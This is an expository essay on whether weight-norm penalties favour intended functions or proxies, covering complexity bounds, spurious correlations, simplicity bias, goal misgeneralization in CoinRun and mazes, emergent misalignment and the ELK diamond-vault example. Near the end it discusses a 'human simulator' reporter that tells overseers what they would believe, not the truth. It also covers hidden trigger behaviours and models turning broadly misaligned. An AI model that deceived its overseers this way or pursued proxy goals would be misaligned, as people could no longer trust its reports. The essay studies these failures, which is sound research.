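Suppose a proxy has a circuit of 1,000 gates and the intended function has one of 100,000. Ignoring constants and setting ε to 1, Jacot's bounds put the ResNet measure between the square root of the number of gates and the number itself, which is 32 to 1,000 for the proxy and 316 to 100,000 for the intended function. These ranges overlap, so the intended function could have the lower measure even though its circuit is a hundred times larger. The order would be just as uncertain if the intended function had the smaller circuit. For the bounds to guarantee that the function with the larger circuit has the higher measure, that circuit would need more than about a million gates, the square of 1,000.

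Musat's formula has no such squaring, but it is exact only in the limit. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,200 weights of minimal size. Adding 50 bits to the program adds about 2.3 weights. If an intended function and a proxy share most of their code and differ in length by 50 bits, the formula would have to be accurate to about one part in 20,000 to distinguish them.

At a million bits, the terms that vanish in the limit are far larger than that. Each row below applies a different part of the argument to the same program.

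| Calculation for a million-bit program | Weights of minimal size |
|---|---|
| K/log₂ K | 50,200 |
| Lower bound, if each weight takes exactly log₂ n bits to describe | 62,700 |
| Lower bound, if each weight takes ten bits more than that | 39,600 |
| Musat's stored matrix, without the reading circuit | 375,000 |

The ten bits are only an illustration, since the proof does not give the actual number. The matrix is so large because Musat chose its dimensions to get the right limit, not to reduce the number of weights at any particular length.

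The reading circuit can add even more, because many of its weights have size 1 instead of δ. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives a squared norm of about 500 for a million-bit program, while the reading circuit's weights of size 1 may contribute up to 22,700. In this construction, the bound on their contribution falls below the formula's value only when the program is longer than 2⁹⁰⁰ bits, far more than any physical computer could store. A more efficient design might approach the limit much sooner, so these figures are specific to the proof and don't give the true minimum norm. But the proof can't be used to rank two million-bit programs that differ by 50 bits.

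The theorem can order functions whose program lengths differ by a fixed factor. If one program is always twice as long as the other, the ratio of their norms approaches 2 as both grow, so the longer program eventually has the larger norm. How long the programs must be before this happens depends on the terms that the theorem leaves out.

The same problem affects a further result about training with a penalty. Musat measures the loss in bits and adds a norm penalty of suitable strength. A function's total description is its program plus the information needed to correct its errors. If the shortest total description for a task is about a million bits, the penalty is about 20 bits per minimal weight. For the function with the lowest sum of loss and penalty, the ratio of its total description length to the shortest possible length approaches 1. A proxy whose total description is 50 bits longer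 than the intended function's would also meet this standard, so the function with the lowest sum need not be the one with the shortest description.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the norm with training objectives that measure description length more directly. Minimizing them gives the shortest description up to an additive constant, in the limit of growing computing resources. This is a tighter guarantee than a ratio that approaches 1, but a constant above 50 bits would still hide a 50-bit difference. According to the paper, such objectives may also be hard to optimize.

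### The choice of programming language

K(f) depends on the language in which the programs are written. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through a translator, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most the length of a translator (the invariance theorem). If the translator is 10,000 bits long, switching changes the length of a million-bit program by at most 1%, but it could easily change which of two programs is shorter if their lengths differ by 50 bits.

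Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why the invariance theorem is less reassuring than it seems. For any two fixed languages, the complexity per symbol becomes the same in both as sequences get longer. But for a single fixed sequence, the difference in complexity between two languages "can be literally anything", depending on which languages are chosen.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, where results wrap around at 19. The data map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit the data, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The function x is shorter in ordinary notation, but the cubic could be shorter in a language that has it as a built-in operation. Any preference among functions amounts to a preference for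 short descriptions in some language.

The minimum weight norm does not depend on a choice of language, because the network's architecture and precision determine it completely. But Musat's theorem holds for every standard language. If the intended function has the shorter program in one language and the proxy has the shorter program in another, the theorem is consistent with either function having the lower norm.

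Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for a reader who has memorized the play. Concepts a network has already learned could shorten the description of an intended function in the same way.

### Minimum weights and random weights

Both theorems concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Jacot leaves the behaviour of gradient descent to future work, and Musat restricts the main results to global optima. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every function f, so no practical training method is guaranteed to find the shortest program.

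Small weights might also favour short programs in a different way, if networks with randomly drawn small weights tended to compute simple functions. The benchmark is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. In Musat's formulation, it gives each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A function whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's is therefore about a thousand times as probable.

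Musat found no such match for looped transformers. Suppose a designer draws every weight independently from the same distribution and keeps enlarging the network. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, the nonzero weights are so sparse that they almost never form a working path, and almost every network produces no output.

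Giving each function a probability that shrinks exponentially with its minimum norm does not work either. The number of functions with programs of up to k bits grows almost as fast as 2ᵏ, but each function's probability shrinks only exponentially in k/log₂ k, so the probabilities add up to infinity. Musat describes these findings as partial. Random weights with an unlimited expected number of nonzero entries might still produce a sensible distribution over programs, and earlier work on networks without loops had positive results.

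Bushnaq studied a similar question for learners that start with a uniform distribution over weights and update it by Bayes' rule. If two conjectures held, replacing programs with neural networks would matter little more than switching programming languages. One of them is that networks can match programs, which Bushnaq expects to fail for many architectures, such as families of polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since they can run any program within their limits of time and memory. Proving this turned out to be harder than expected, and Bushnaq thinks the ability to run programs may not be enough.

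## Proxies that need exceptions

The theorems about circuits and programs are too coarse to rank an intended function against a close rival. Approximate proxies allow a more precise comparison, at least for linear classifiers, where researchers have worked out how much memorizing the exceptions adds to the norm. The proxy has the lower norm only if its total norm, including the exceptions, is less than the norm the intended function needs to fit the same examples.

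### A classifier with room to memorize

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied a linear classifier with the labels +1 and −1. Each input has an intended feature, which they call core, equal to the label plus random noise, and a proxy feature, which they call spurious, equal to another attribute plus random noise. In Waterbirds, for example, that attribute is the background. The attribute matches the label in most training examples (the majority) and is its opposite in the rest (the minority).

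Every input also contains a long vector of random noise, unrelated to the label or the attribute, that makes memorizing possible. When this vector has many more entries than there are examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the score on that example but barely affects the score on any other, in training or afterwards. The paper defines an example as memorized when this multiple exceeds a fixed threshold. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, their contributions to the norm add up, so the norm grows with the number of memorized examples.

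With enough noise features, many settings of the weights give every training example a margin of at least 1. Sagawa and colleagues compare those that put no weight on the intended feature with those that put no weight on the proxy, assuming that the proxy feature is much less noisy than the intended one. If n is the number of training examples, m the number in the minority and s² the squared length of a noise vector, then with high probability

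lowest norm using the proxy ≤ A + B · m/s²,

lowest norm using the intended feature ≥ C · n/s²,

where A, B and C are constants. The norm of the proxy classifier grows with the number of exceptions, and that of the intended classifier grows with the whole training set.

The proof of the upper bound constructs a classifier that gives the proxy feature a weight of 1.3125. Under the paper's assumptions, this feature lies within 0.2 of +1 or −1 in every training example, so each majority example gets a score of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 in the right direction, just over the margin. A minority example gets up to 1.2 × 1.3125 = 1.575 in the wrong direction. Its noise vector must therefore contribute about 2.6 in the right direction, which adds about 6.8/s² to the norm. The total is roughly 1.7 + 6.8m/s².

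The lower bound has to hold for every classifier that ignores the proxy. Suppose the noise in the intended feature has variance 1. The feature then has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, and no positive weight on it can bring those examples to the margin. A negative weight fails on far more examples. The classifier therefore has to use the noise vectors to bring a fixed share of all n examples to the margin, and each of those examples adds at least a fixed amount to the norm.

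These bounds leave out classifiers that use both features, and the minimum-norm solution may well be one. Sagawa and colleagues address this case by bounding how many majority examples the minimum-norm solution can memorize. Its norm cannot exceed that of the proxy classifier just described, so under the theorem's conditions it can memorize at most one majority example in 200. The intended feature is too noisy to bring the other 99.5% to the margin by itself, so the proxy must contribute much of the score. On new minority examples, the same proxy weight pushes the score toward the wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features, the minimum-norm solution is wrong on at least two-thirds of new examples in the worst group, meaning the combination of label and attribute with the highest error rate.

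The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, so it applies only to training sets of more than 200,000 examples. These minimums make the proof work and don't mark where the ranking changes.

### A thousand examples, step by step

A simplified version shows where that point lies. It has 1,000 training examples, a proxy feature with no noise, an intended feature with noise of variance 1, and exactly perpendicular noise vectors of length 1. The proxy contradicts the label in m examples.

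If the classifier puts weight u on the proxy and none on the intended feature, a majority example gets u from the proxy and needs 1 − u from its noise vector. A minority example gets −u and needs 1 + u. For u between 0 and 1, the norm is

u² + (1000 − m)(1 − u)² + m(1 + u)².

With 10 contradicting examples, u = 1 gives 1 + 0 + 10 × 4 = 41. Most of the norm comes from the exceptions, at 4 each, because each noise vector has to lift its example from −1 to +1. The best choice of u is (1000 − 2m)/1001, here 0.979, and the norm is then

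1000 − (1000 − 2m)²/1001,

which is 40.6 for m = 10.

Now put weight c on the intended feature and none on the proxy. Write the intended feature as the label times 1 + z, where z follows a standard bell curve. An example gets c(1 + z) and needs whatever is missing from 1, so the expected norm is

c² + 1000 × average of max(0, 1 − c(1 + z))².

At c = 0 the classifier memorizes everything and the norm is 1,000. The norm falls to about 481 at c = 0.5, reaches a minimum of 462.8 near c = 0.67, and rises to about 501 at c = 1. It doesn't depend on the number of contradicting examples, since this classifier doesn't use the proxy.

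The proxy classifier has a lower norm than the intended classifier with 133 contradicting examples (461.8 compared with 462.8) and a higher norm with 134 (464.7). The intended classifier's norm of 462.8 is an average over random training sets. It varies by about 25 from one set to another, which moves the crossover by about eight examples either way.

The table also includes the minimum-norm solution, which may use both features, and its accuracy on new conflicting examples, where the proxy contradicts the label.

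| Contradicting examples | Norm, proxy only | Norm, intended feature only | Norm, both features | Correct on new conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 463 | 37 | almost none |
| 50 | 191 | 463 | 138 | 21% |
| 134 | 465 | 463 | 271 | about half |
| 500 | 1,000 | 463 | 463 | 84% |

With 10 exceptions, the minimum-norm solution gives the proxy a weight of 0.98 and the intended feature only 0.19, so it behaves almost exactly like the proxy. At the crossover between the two pure classifiers, the two weights are nearly equal. With 500 exceptions, the proxy carries no information and gets no weight. The 84% in the last row is the best the intended feature allows, because noise gives it the wrong sign in the other 16%. Reliance on the proxy therefore fades gradually as exceptions accumulate, without a sudden change at the crossover.

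The crossover depends heavily on the noise in the intended feature. If the noise variance is 1/4 instead of 1, the norm of the intended classifier drops from 463 to about 79, and the proxy classifier has the higher norm from about 20 contradicting examples onward. With no noise, the intended classifier's norm drops to about 1, and a single contradicting example gives the proxy classifier the higher norm, about 5. Shortening the noise vectors barely moves the crossover, because it raises the norm needed for memorizing by the same proportion in both classifiers.

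In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) found that relative noise also affects what networks with one hidden layer learn early in training. If the minority is small and the proxy is much less noisy relative to its size than the intended feature, the proxy almost entirely determines the network's output on majority examples. Their result concerns how training proceeds and does not compare weight norms.

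### Image classifiers and the subsampling result

Sagawa and colleagues also tested image classifiers. In one task, the classifier had to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces in which few of the men were blond. They trained ResNets of increasing width and upweighted the rare groups so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally in the loss. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. Wide networks fitted all the training data, but their worst-group error was over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit all the data.

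The linear model may explain why upweighting stopped helping. The minimum-norm solution depends only on the requirement that every training example reach the margin. Counting an example ten times doesn't change that requirement, but removing examples does. Sagawa and colleagues deleted photographs at random until all four groups were as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A wide network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrow network, and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 11.3%.

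In the 1,000-example case, deleting data can reverse which classifier has the lower norm. With 10 contradicting examples, the proxy classifier has a norm of 41 and the intended classifier has a norm of 463. Deleting 980 majority examples leaves 10 majority and 10 contradicting examples. The intended classifier then has only 20 noisy examples to fit, and its norm falls to about 10. The proxy classifier still has to fit its 10 exceptions, but it no longer has the advantage it got from a large majority, and its norm is 20.

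The image experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, because they measured error rates rather than weight norms. The CelebA networks also used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network so that shrinking a layer's weights barely changes its output. A small weight norm in such networks therefore does not necessarily indicate a simple function.

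The finding that larger models do worse also depends on the training method. Without upweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues trained several architectures without upweighting and found that larger models never did worse on the rarest groups. Networks that started from random weights did about equally well at every size. Pretrained networks, which had already learned from another dataset, improved with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models can hurt the worst group in some cases but generally help when combined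 with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

These results are consistent with the norm calculation, because the calculation compares functions for a given set of features and pretraining changes the features. If a pretrained network separates waterbirds from landbirds cleanly, the intended feature is less noisy, and the calculation gives the intended classifier a much lower norm. Pham and colleagues leave the reason for the improvement to future work, so this is only a possible explanation.

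### Evidence that networks store exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization directly. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on Waterbirds, then switched off up to three of the channels to which the loss was most sensitive. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern. Accuracy on the training photographs shifted by up to 12 percentage points in the minority groups and by only about 2 in the majority groups. Switching off the channels with the largest weights instead had similar effects. Accuracy on new minority photographs stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if those channels held information about particular training photographs.

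This only partly fits the picture of a shared rule plus separately stored exceptions. The network correctly classified just 48% of the training landbirds on water and 70% of the training waterbirds on land. It memorized some exceptions and misclassified the rest, whereas the minimum-norm theorems describe a classifier that fits all of them.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared a classifier's behavior when it could memorize training examples and when it could not. They used a linear setup close to that of Sagawa and colleagues, in which the proxy agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and had larger values than the intended feature. The classifier relied on the proxy at first in every run. It later shifted to the intended feature when the inputs had no noise features, because it could not fit the minority any other way. When the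 inputs had noise features, it memorized the minority and kept using the proxy. The paper also proves a version of this result in the limit where weight decay vanishes and the amount of data grows.

Bayat and colleagues then changed the training objective to discourage memorizing. During training, their method shifts the main network's scores using the predictions of auxiliary networks on examples those networks have not trained on. Examples that the auxiliary networks get wrong then produce a higher loss, which pushes the main network to find a pattern that covers them. On CelebA, with no group labels at any stage, accuracy on the worst group rose from 54.3% to 89.9%. On Waterbirds, it rose from 66.4% to 88.1%. These gains support the view that memorized exceptions help keep a proxy in use, although the method changes the loss rather than the norm penalty.

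### An intended feature that is never wrong

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the proxy has the lower norm because the intended feature is noisy. They note that this need not hold in practice, and that a classifier based on the intended features might be highly accurate but still have a high norm because it is complex. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies training in a case like this, where the right answer depends on whether two inputs match. That is harder to learn than a proxy that can be read from a single direction, and the proxy comes to dominate when the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero.

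Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether a classifier would still use a proxy if the intended features were perfectly informative and a linear classifier could use them. In many photographs, for example, an animal's shape is enough to identify it.

The simplest case suggests that a minimum-norm classifier would not rely on the proxy. In this case, the intended feature equals the label exactly, the proxy is +1 or −1, and there are no noise features. With weight c on the intended feature and u on the proxy, majority examples require c + u ≥ 1 and minority examples require c − u ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are c = 1 and u = 0, so the classifier ignores the proxy even if only one example in a million contradicts it.

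On real data, unlike in this case, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needed larger weights as the number of training images grew. They passed images of handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units and trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with a margin of 1 on every image. They saw the same growth on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. They do not explain it, but suspect that a larger sample contains more rare and difficult examples.

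Fitting a small minority therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, the classifier can fit the majority with the proxy and use the intended features only to correct the minority, instead of fitting everything with the intended features.

Their bound uses the length of a weight vector, which is the square root of its norm. Let A be the length of the shortest vector on the intended features that gives every training example a margin of 1, and M the length of the shortest one that does so for the minority alone. If the proxy takes the values +1 and −1, the weight that the minimum-norm solution gives it satisfies, up to small corrections,

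1 − 2√(M/A) ≤ proxy weight ≤ A/M − 1.

The lower bound on the proxy weight applies when the skew is large enough. At M/A = 0.04, it is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Reversing the proxy on an example changes its score by twice the proxy weight, which is at least 1.2 here. A training example exactly at the margin of 1 would then score −0.2 or lower and be misclassified. The upper bound at this ratio is 24, which is too loose to be useful.

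The argument behind the lower bound is short, and actual numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose A = 50 and M = 2.

- Using the intended features alone takes a norm of 50² = 2,500.
- A proxy weight of 1 brings every majority example to the margin by itself, provided that the vector fitted to the minority does not misclassify any of them. It pushes every minority example to −1, so the intended features must contribute 2 there, which takes a vector of length 2M = 4. The total norm is 1 + 4² = 17.
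- The minimum-norm solution therefore has a norm of at most 17 and a length of at most 4.12. If its proxy weight is w, with w below 1, the intended features must contribute at least 1 − w on every example, which takes a length of at least 50(1 − w). So 50(1 − w) ≤ 4.12, and w is at least 0.92.

The direct calculation gives a figure higher than 0.6 because the published formula is deliberately loose. Nagarajan and colleagues write that they kept the result simple and could have tightened the proof in several places.

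Their experiments follow the same pattern. On the digit task, they added a proxy and reversed its relation to the label after training. Accuracy fell more when the proxy had matched the label more closely in training. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line as the proxy lost at least 10% of its accuracy when the colours changed. For the ResNet, they offer the norm argument as an intuition, not a theorem.

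### When the intended function has the lower norm

Both arguments hold only if the intended function requires a large norm on the whole training set compared with the norm needed to handle the exceptions. Balancing the groups removes that difference. In the 1,000-example case, 500 exceptions give the proxy classifier a norm of 1,000, the same as memorizing every example. In Nagarajan and colleagues' model, a minority that makes up half the data needs weights almost as large as the full dataset does. If M/A is 0.9, the upper bound on the proxy weight is 0.11.

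Unequal groups do not always produce a skew. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one in which the proxy agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The proxy predicts the label well in this dataset, but the minority still contains every original image, so fitting it takes as much norm as fitting the whole dataset. M/A is therefore 1, and the bound implies that the minimum-norm solution gives the proxy zero weight. Networks trained on the repeated images still relied on the proxy more than networks trained on the two equal copies, which Nagarajan and colleagues attribute to the slow convergence of gradient descent.

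More data can also change which function has the lower norm, depending on why the intended function has a high norm. If its feature is noisy, as in the model of Sagawa and colleagues, both norms grow in proportion to the size of the training set, so the ranking depends only on the share of examples that contradict the proxy. In the simplified case, the ranking flips at a share of about 13%.

If an intended function has no noise and some fixed setting of the weights computes it with a margin of at least 1 on every possible input, the norm needed to fit the training data with the intended features can never exceed the norm of that setting. The growth that Nagarajan and colleagues observed would then eventually have to stop. The norm of the proxy, however, keeps growing if the classifier must memorize each exception separately. If each exception adds 4 to the norm, a proxy that 5% of examples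 contradict reaches a norm of 10,000 at about 50,000 training examples, and one that 1% contradict reaches it at about 250,000. Beyond those sizes, an intended function with a norm of 10,000 has a lower norm than the proxy.

Correcting the minority with the intended features also stops giving a lower norm once M is more than about half of A, because the norm of this solution, 1 + 4M², then exceeds A². As the minority grows, it includes more of the difficult examples, and M rises towards the same ceiling as A. An approximate proxy can therefore have a lower norm than the intended objective on a small dataset but a higher one on a larger dataset with the same proportions. More data of the same kind does not have this effect on an exact proxy, which has no exceptions to memorize.

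## Proxies that fit every training example

An exact proxy fits the training data as well as the intended function does, so a norm penalty favours whichever of the two the network can represent with a smaller weight norm.

### Rules that training never uses

The usual argument that the proxy has a lower weight norm is that an intended function often contains distinctions that make no difference on the training examples, and a network that omits them may need less weight.

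Part of this argument has a short proof for ReLU networks. Suppose the smallest-norm network that computes the intended function has a unit that outputs zero on every training example but affects the output on other inputs. Setting that unit's weights to zero lowers the norm and leaves every training output unchanged, so the intended function can't be the minimum-norm solution. For example, if the intended function is the absolute value and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 10, the unit for negative inputs never fires in training, and deleting it halves the norm.

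The same proof applies to unwanted behaviour. Suppose a network does what its designer wants except when it sees a trigger that never appears in training. Deleting the units that fire only on the trigger also lowers the norm. A norm penalty therefore discourages special cases that go unused in training, whether they are safeguards or hazards.

The closest evidence to a direct comparison of norms comes from language models. When researchers train a model further on harmful answers from one narrow domain, such as medicine, it often starts giving harmful answers in unrelated domains, which is called emergent misalignment. The model could fit the same examples by answering harmfully only in that domain. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn this narrow solution, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. According to a related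 post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the general solution has a lower training loss "including when accounting for norm". The researchers used an extra penalty to obtain the narrow solution, and when they removed the penalty and kept training, the model went back to the general solution.

This fits the argument about unused conditions, because training only on medical examples never tests whether the model can tell medical questions from others. But the two solutions did not have equal loss, so this doesn't cleanly compare the weight norm each one requires. A comment on the post suggests that the difference could come from loss rather than norm, because the narrow solution needs an "if-medical" test and the loss is very high whenever that test misfires.

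In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial properties of the training data. It also reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment quickly largely because of differences in response length.

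### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. An agent trying to reach the coin would therefore make much the same moves in every level as an agent trying to go right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They sometimes collected it anyway, since a player running right often bumps into it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50%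 for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" needs no coin detector, so it looks like the function with the lower weight norm. But a further test showed that it is not the only proxy that fits every training example. The agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward, were built on a shared network. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the player stood just left of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

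This may be because the actor and the critic can leave out different information. The actor can output the same direction almost everywhere, so it doesn't need to represent where the level ends. The critic has to estimate how soon the reward will come, which requires some sign that the end is near. If so, which proxy has the lowest weight norm depends on what the network has to output, even when the experience is the same.

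When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, "go right" became only an approximate proxy, and agents pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. They did not learn the exact proxy that was still available, which was to run to the last fifth and only then look for the coin. That rule adds a condition to the intended one.

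A maze experiment gave a less encouraging result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position within increasingly large regions around the corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape.

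Langosco and colleagues suggest that proxies tend to be easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they lead to success more often. Neither they nor the replications measured R(f), and Langosco and colleagues don't list weight decay among their training settings. The experiments therefore show which function training found, but it is still a guess that this function had the smaller norm.

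### Two features that are always right

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could control each feature's complexity. In the simplest feature, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. In a more complex feature, the 5-slab, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Both features predict the label perfectly.

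Shah and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 examples with one simple feature and 49 slabs. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to about 0.5, while shuffling all the slabs together left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 slabs. When they removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that the networks were able to learn the slabs.

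They repeated the test with images that each had a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues measured complexity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary and did not compute R(f) either. For a network with one hidden layer and no penalty on biases, the formula for functions of one variable gives the norm for each feature. The bands are 0.2 apart, so the output has to change by 2 over a distance of 0.2, which requires a slope of 10. A single threshold needs one ReLU unit with that slope. With several bands, the slope has to change from 10 to −10 or back inside every band except the two outermost.

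| Feature used alone | Linear pieces | Weight norm at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 1 | 20 |
| 5-slab | 4 | 120 |
| 7-slab | 6 | 200 |

Here, ranking single features by norm gives the same order as ranking them by number of pieces, but a combination of features could still have a lower norm than any of them. Shah and colleagues expected a network with a large margin to use simple and complex features together, and were surprised that trained networks didn't.

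Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for a smaller dataset in which this can be checked. One coordinate is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. A second coordinate is either +1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The remaining coordinates are noise. They prove that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. They write that a "large-margin" network should give the first two coordinates equal weight, but they define margin as the distance from an example to the decision boundary.

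Using the first coordinate alone, however, gives the lowest possible weight norm. Leaving the noise aside, the average output on the two kinds of positive example has to exceed the output on the negative ones by at least 2. A ReLU unit whose incoming weights have length 1 and whose outgoing weight is 1 can contribute at most 2 to this difference, and only if it ignores the second coordinate. The lowest possible norm is therefore 2, while using the second coordinate alone requires 8. In this dataset, the function that training found is the one with the smallest norm.

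That agreement depends on scale. If the first coordinate were ±a instead of ±1, using it alone would require a norm of 2/a, which is more than 8 when a is below 1/4. Shah and colleagues state that their result still holds when the simple coordinate has a significantly smaller margin than the complex one, but they don't say how much smaller. If it holds when a is below 1/4, gradient descent chooses the feature that requires the larger norm.

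Networks in their experiments still made no use of the complex features when trained with weight decay at a strength of 0.01. They also relied on the simple feature alone when noise made it right only 95% of the time, even though the 7-slabs were always right.

Later work has mostly studied how this preference develops. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that a network's features cluster around a few directions early in training, however wide the hidden layer is. On data where the label depends on whether two inputs match, the bias grows stronger later in training, so Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features from the middle of training may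 transfer better to new situations.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. A learner switches from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once there is enough data that the feature's better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than the longer rule adds. An exact proxy already predicts the training labels perfectly, so on this account no amount of similar data causes the switch.

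It may be possible to keep networks from neglecting the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same combined digit and photograph images. It treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of training as the features, and obtains networks that use the photographs.

### The honest reporter and the human simulator

In CoinRun, designers can expose the proxy by moving the coin. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where designers may not be able to run a similar test, because people cannot tell which answers are right in the situations that matter.

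An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. To predict well, it must model what will happen in the room, including events the camera will miss. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply training answers for situations simple enough for them to be confident of the truth.

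Two reporters fit these answers perfectly. The honest reporter finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief replaces the camera feed with a picture of the diamond, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

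Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter's complexity, which their pseudocode measures as the sum of the reporter's squared weights. They use this sum as a stand-in for complexity in general and note that a realistic version would need care with the architecture. The penalty seems at first to favour the honest reporter, which needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think the world works and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The honest reporter's advantage could be greater if it answers just one kind of question, since it then needs to translate only a few concepts.

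The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as a set of solid objects, the honest reporter can translate that into an answer fairly simply. Translation becomes harder if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or fields. The simulator's task stays the same because it needs only the video and the human model, so at some point the honest reporter may become more complex than the simulator.

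Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The honest reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator has to store only how objects behave, and they expect its complexity to grow more slowly. If the honest reporter's complexity were n for a pattern of n cells, and the simulator's were 1,000 + √n, the honest reporter would be simpler up to about 1,032 cells. At 10,000 cells, its complexity would be 10,000, compared with 1,100 for the simulator.

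How far this carries over to weight norm depends on the network. A looped transformer could generate a regular pattern from a short program, and its norm would then depend on the program's length instead of the number of cells. Only patterns with no short description would raise the norm as the example assumes.

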